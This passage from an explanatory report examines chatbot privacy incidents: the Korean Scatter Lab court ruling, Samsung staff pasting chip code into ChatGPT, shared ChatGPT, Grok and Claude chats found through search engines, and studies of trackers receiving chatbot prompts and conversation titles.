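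The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the users on June 12, 2025, almost four and a half years later. According to Hogan Lovells' summary, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that the company had not obtained clear and meaningful consent. It also rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that the data was sufficiently pseudonymised and that training the chatbot did not require consent because it was "scientific research".

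On the PIPC's findings, the research defence was weak. The special rules for pseudonymised data apply only to data that a company has in fact pseudonymised, and the PIPC found that Scatter Lab had trained the model on messages that still contained names and phone numbers. Park had written in 2021 that the rules allowed companies to use pseudonymised data to develop new services, so a commercial purpose did not necessarily rule the defence out.

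The court awarded each person between 100,000 won (about $73) and 400,000 won, according to Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. Even the lowest award was about 580 times the PIPC's penalty per user. Neither Lee nor Hogan Lovells gives the number of successful plaintiffs, which may differ from the 286 early applicants because some may have dropped out and others may have joined later. About 260 awards of 400,000 won would cost Scatter Lab as much as the entire penalty. If all 600,000 users could claim the minimum, the company would owe 60 billion won.

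Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July 2025, and Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as under appeal. The award may be overturned, as the Italian fine against OpenAI was, although the reason in that case was jurisdiction. The PIPC's 2021 decision does not depend on the outcome of the appeal.

Since the judgment, the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) has ruled on a case in which phone customers demanded that their provider stop pseudonymising their data for research and statistics. On July 18, 2025, it overturned a judgment in the customers' favour and sent the case back to the Seoul High Court. Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, criticised what appears to be the same ruling as a badly reasoned attempt to encourage pseudonymisation. The ruling may make it easier for companies to pseudonymise data over their customers' objections. It helps Scatter Lab less, because the company's problem in the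 district court was that it had not pseudonymised the messages well enough.

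## What reporters and researchers found: Samsung, searchable chats and third-party trackers

No regulator appears to have published findings on the Samsung leaks, whereas South Korea's privacy regulator investigated Scatter Lab before ruling on Lee Luda. Nearly every detail of the leaks comes from one article in the Korean business magazine Economist Korea, *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Jeong, 2023). It reported on March 30 that Samsung's chip division had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT from March 11. Within 20 days the company had identified three leaks, even though it had warned employees not to enter private information.

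### The three cases at Samsung

One employee got an error from a program that downloaded data from a semiconductor measurement database, pasted its source code into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. Another pasted in code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, converted the recording to text with an app from the Korean company Naver, and gave the text to ChatGPT to produce minutes. The recording had passed through Naver's software before the text reached OpenAI, though Jeong treats only the ChatGPT step as a leak.

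Samsung responded by limiting each question to 1,024 bytes, which is about 1,000 English letters or 340 Korean characters in the most common encoding. The limit would have stopped an employee from pasting in a long program all at once, but the employee could still have sent it in pieces, and many secrets are short enough to fit in one question.

Jeong quoted Samsung's internal notices but named no source, and a Samsung official declined to confirm the leaks because they were an internal matter. Other outlets added little. Dark Reading's *Samsung Engineers Feed Sensitive Data to ChatGPT, Sparking Workplace AI Warnings* repeats the three cases from Economist Korea, and Samsung did not answer the outlet's questions. Tom's Hardware changed a detail, reporting that the third employee had wanted a presentation.

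Samsung itself provided better evidence in May. Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, wrote that a company memo mentioned an employee leaking data to a chatbot but gave no specifics. It is therefore fairly certain that a leak occurred, but the descriptions of the three cases still depend on Jeong.

### Whether the secrets went any further

According to Jeong, the employees sent company secrets to OpenAI's servers, and Samsung told its staff that it could not get data like this back. That was a serious loss of control even if nobody at OpenAI ever looked at the code.

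Jeong also wrote that the code had become "learning data" for an American company. Jeong inferred this from OpenAI's general practice. OpenAI said it could train on what people typed into ChatGPT, but that does not establish that it trained on these prompts. Dark Reading repeated the inference as fact, citing security analysts who believed that everything users share with ChatGPT ends up in its training data. CIO Dive more carefully described both training on company data and exposure of that data to other users as fears.

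On April 4, Clarke (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT leaking Samsung chip secrets is iceberg's tip* that ChatGPT had "started sharing confidential information". He attributed this to the technology outlet DigiTimes, which had relied on Korean media. His claim went much further than that of Jeong, who had written only that secrets could reach other people. Jeong, Gordon and Dark Reading do not quote any ChatGPT answer containing Samsung material.

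The timing also makes the claim unlikely. ChatGPT's model does not learn from a message as soon as it arrives. OpenAI would have had to add the code to its training data, then train and release a new model that had memorised it, all within 24 days of the chip division's first access. Someone retelling the story probably mistook a warning that this could happen for a report that it had.

### From a ban to a company-wide contract

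Samsung's often-cited ban on ChatGPT after the leaks applied to its Device eXperience (DX) division, which makes phones and home appliances, Kim (2023) reported in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. A memo of April 28 barred the division's staff from using ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot on computers, tablets and phones at work. The chip division, where the leaks had happened, restricted such tools but did not ban them entirely.

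Samsung called the ban temporary, but it seems to have lasted about three years. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*, wrote that the company had restricted outside AI services over security concerns and encouraged staff to use its own system, Gauss. Nam gives no dates for the restriction, so this is only indirect evidence of the policy in 2025. TechBriefly (2026) reported that Samsung's chairman signed a letter of intent with OpenAI's chief executive in September 2025. Samsung may have been arranging to do business with OpenAI while many of its employees still could not use ChatGPT at work.

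DX employees gained official access to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on June 12, 2026. Reports disagree about when the chip division got access. Nam wrote on June 11 that the division had not yet set a date, but TechBriefly reported that it had already been using Claude and added ChatGPT on June 12. On June 21, OpenAI announced in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) that access would cover all the company's employees in South Korea, including those in the chip division, and all DX employees worldwide.

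Samsung now uses ChatGPT Enterprise, a business version with security and access controls. OpenAI said in April 2023 that it would exclude business subscribers' conversations from training by default. This policy addresses the concern that Samsung's code would end up in a model, but employees still send their prompts to another company. Song (2026), in *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini*, reported continuing concern in June about leaks of chip designs and manufacturing processes.

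The OECD's automatically compiled incident monitor also lists the old leak under June 27, 2026, in an entry titled *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools*, although the entry's AI-generated summary correctly places the leak in 2023. The summary mentions GDPR compliance problems too, but these are absent from Jeong's article and unlikely to arise from source code alone.

A second entry, the OECD's *Shadow AI Causes Corporate Data Leaks and IP Violations* (2026), is dated April and gives Samsung as an example of employees using AI without authorisation. But the chip division had authorised ChatGPT, and the employees broke the rules by entering confidential material. Anyone counting entries by date could conclude that Samsung had two leaks in 2026.

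### ChatGPT's tick box and Grok's share button

Samsung's employees knew they were giving text to a chatbot, but many people who shared ChatGPT and Grok chats in mid-2025 seem not to have known that strangers could find those chats through Google.

To make a ChatGPT conversation searchable, a user had to click "Share" and then tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". A caveat about search engines appeared below the box in smaller, lighter text, according to a news report that David (2025) quoted on a mailing list in *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*. Fast Company's *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations* reports that a Google search for the part of the web address common to all the share links returned nearly 4,500 conversations. Many contained no personal details, but others described addiction, abuse or mental illness, sometimes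 with enough information to identify the writer.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had no such box. Its share button created a page that search engines could list, without warning the user. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 Grok chats, including medical questions and at least one password. Forbes, which broke the story, contacted two users who had not known their chats were public.

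OpenAI initially defended its label as "sufficiently clear" but removed the option within days. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, explained that the feature had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*).

The company's initial position had some merit, because users had to take two deliberate steps and the text did mention search engines. But Stuckey conceded in his explanation that some people might not understand the label. "Discoverable" could easily mean that a friend with the link can open the chat, and the mention of search engines was in the small print. The removal does not prove that most users misread the box, since some may have wanted an audience. Only OpenAI could have known how many people ticked it, and even OpenAI may not have known why.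 Even a small proportion of mistakes was reason enough to remove a feature that could publish someone's account of abuse.

### How many chats were exposed

Fast Company warned that its figure was probably too low. A researcher later collected a much larger set, described in 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*, which included confidential contracts and conversations about relationships. CPO Magazine's *OpenAI Blocks ChatGPT Conversations From Indexing by Search Engines* mistakenly attributes the larger estimate, which it gives as more than 100,000, to Fast Company.

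OpenAI asked Google to remove the links. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the Internet Archive had already saved copies of more than 100,000 of the shared chats, and OpenAI had not asked for their removal. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* gives another count, which covers several chatbots.

| Chats | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
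| Nearly 4,500 | ChatGPT chats in a Google search | Fast Company |
| Nearly 100,000 | ChatGPT chats that Google had listed and a researcher collected | 404 Media |
| More than 100,000 | ChatGPT chats in the Internet Archive | AI Incident Database |
| More than 130,000 | Chats from several chatbots in the Internet Archive | 404 Media |
| More than 370,000 | Grok chats that search engines had listed | Nolan |

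These figures probably overlap, so adding them together would count some chats twice. The comparison between the two designs also depends on which figure is used. Grok had about 80 times as many searchable chats as Fast Company found for ChatGPT, but less than four times as many as the later researcher collected. Neither ratio measures how often sharing led to exposure, because the number of chats shared on each service is missing. ChatGPT was approaching 700 million weekly users at the time, probably far more than Grok had, so the tick box may well have kept many shared chats out of Google.

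Reporters had better evidence for the searchable chats than for the Samsung incident, because they could find the chats through search and read them. Other people could repeat the search, at least until Google removed the results.

The problem returned a year later. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that Reddit users had found a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared Claude chats. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic said it did not give search engines lists of shared chats and that nobody could guess a link. But search engines can still find a link if its recipient posts it on a public page. The chats soon disappeared from that Google search, though many of the links still worked.

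*User Privacy and Large Language Models* found that Amazon deliberately posted shared conversations with its Nova chatbot for search engines to index, after removing users' names.

### What trackers collected

A chatbot's website may send the subject of a conversation to an advertising company even if the user never clicks "Share". Website owners install third-party trackers to learn which pages people visit and whether advertisements work, and these trackers routinely collect the page's title. Many chatbots generate a title for each conversation from the user's prompt and use it as the page title, so a tracker might send the company that runs it a title such as "Help with anxiety and sleep".

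Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for such transfers on 42 platforms between May 6 and May 20, 2026. Twenty-five were general chatbots, and the others specialised in education, health or law. The researchers accepted any cookie notices, submitted an ordinary prompt and a more sensitive one, and moved between the two conversations. On the health sites, for instance, they described symptoms of anxiety and asked about medication. They recorded everything the browser sent out and searched it for the prompts, the titles and the test account's email address. They excluded transfers to companies that only provided services such as hosting or payments.

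| What the website sent to trackers | General chatbots (25) | Specialised chatbots (17) | Total (42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation titles | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| Exact prompts | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Title or prompt, and the user's email, to the same company | 8 | 7 | 15 |

The totals for titles and prompts count two modes of one service, iAsk, separately. Twenty distinct services therefore sent titles and eight sent prompts.

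Each time the researchers submitted a prompt, You.com sent Google an average of 92 requests containing it. AI Lawyer sent the conversation title and the user's email address together in the same request to Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Some sites first hashed the email address, which means they scrambled it into a fixed code. Hashing gives limited protection because the same address produces the same code on every website that uses the method, so a company can still recognise the person.

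In another experiment, the researchers used a modified browser that logged what each script on a page did. From the logs, they could tell which script had read the title and which user action had triggered the transfer. The scripts collected page information the same way they do on ordinary websites, so Bekos and colleagues regard the trackers' capture of conversations as inadvertent. However, the chatbot companies had chosen to install the trackers on pages where people discuss their health.

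*Tracking Conversations*, a paper published in April 2026, tested 20 chatbots with the single prompt "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen sent some information to a third party, and 15 sent the conversation's web address or identifying code. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both the prompt and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay a visitor's session.

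None of those three is among the nine platforms that Bekos and colleagues found sending exact prompts. The websites may have changed between the tests, but the methods also differed. The April researchers unpacked compressed data before searching it. Bekos and colleagues describe searching for text in its original form and in the encoding used for web addresses. If they did not also unpack compressed data, they may have undercounted the platforms that sent exact prompts. However, their longer sessions could detect titles that reach trackers only after a user has sent a prompt and moved to another conversation.

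Both groups tested websites, not mobile apps, and a user who rejects cookies might get different results. Websites also change quickly. ChatGPT and Grok both sent titles to trackers in the first stage of Bekos and colleagues' study, but had removed the trackers before the later experiment with the modified browser. The April researchers also tested private chat modes where available, and no prompts, titles, names or email addresses reached third parties in those sessions.

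### Transfer to a tracker and exposure to the public

When a prompt reaches Google's advertising system, one company receives it. This does not put the prompt in Google's search results, where an employer or a former partner could look it up. The findings on the 21 platforms are therefore not cases of chats becoming public, though what the recipients did with the data is unknown.

For some people, a transfer to a tracker could still be more serious than a searchable chat. A searchable ChatGPT conversation did not automatically carry the user's name, while a tracking company may receive an email address and use it to connect conversations over several months. Anyone can search Google for a chat, but users have no easy way to discover a transfer to a tracker. The two kinds of exposure are more alike when a tracker receives the web address of a conversation that anyone with the link can open,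 because the company could then read the whole exchange.

The testers accepted cookies, as many people do, but doing so is weak evidence that someone meant to share a medical question with an advertiser. The April researchers found that the privacy policies of Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn named some recipients of user data but omitted Microsoft Clarity, which was receiving the text of conversations. Class-action lawsuits against OpenAI and Perplexity make similar allegations about trackers.

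Outside checks can also reveal files that a company has left open by mistake. In October 2026, the AI service 302.ai exposed 17.6 million stored files, including more than 144,000 chat logs. No one has confirmed malicious access, but outsiders could not rule it out without the company's access records.
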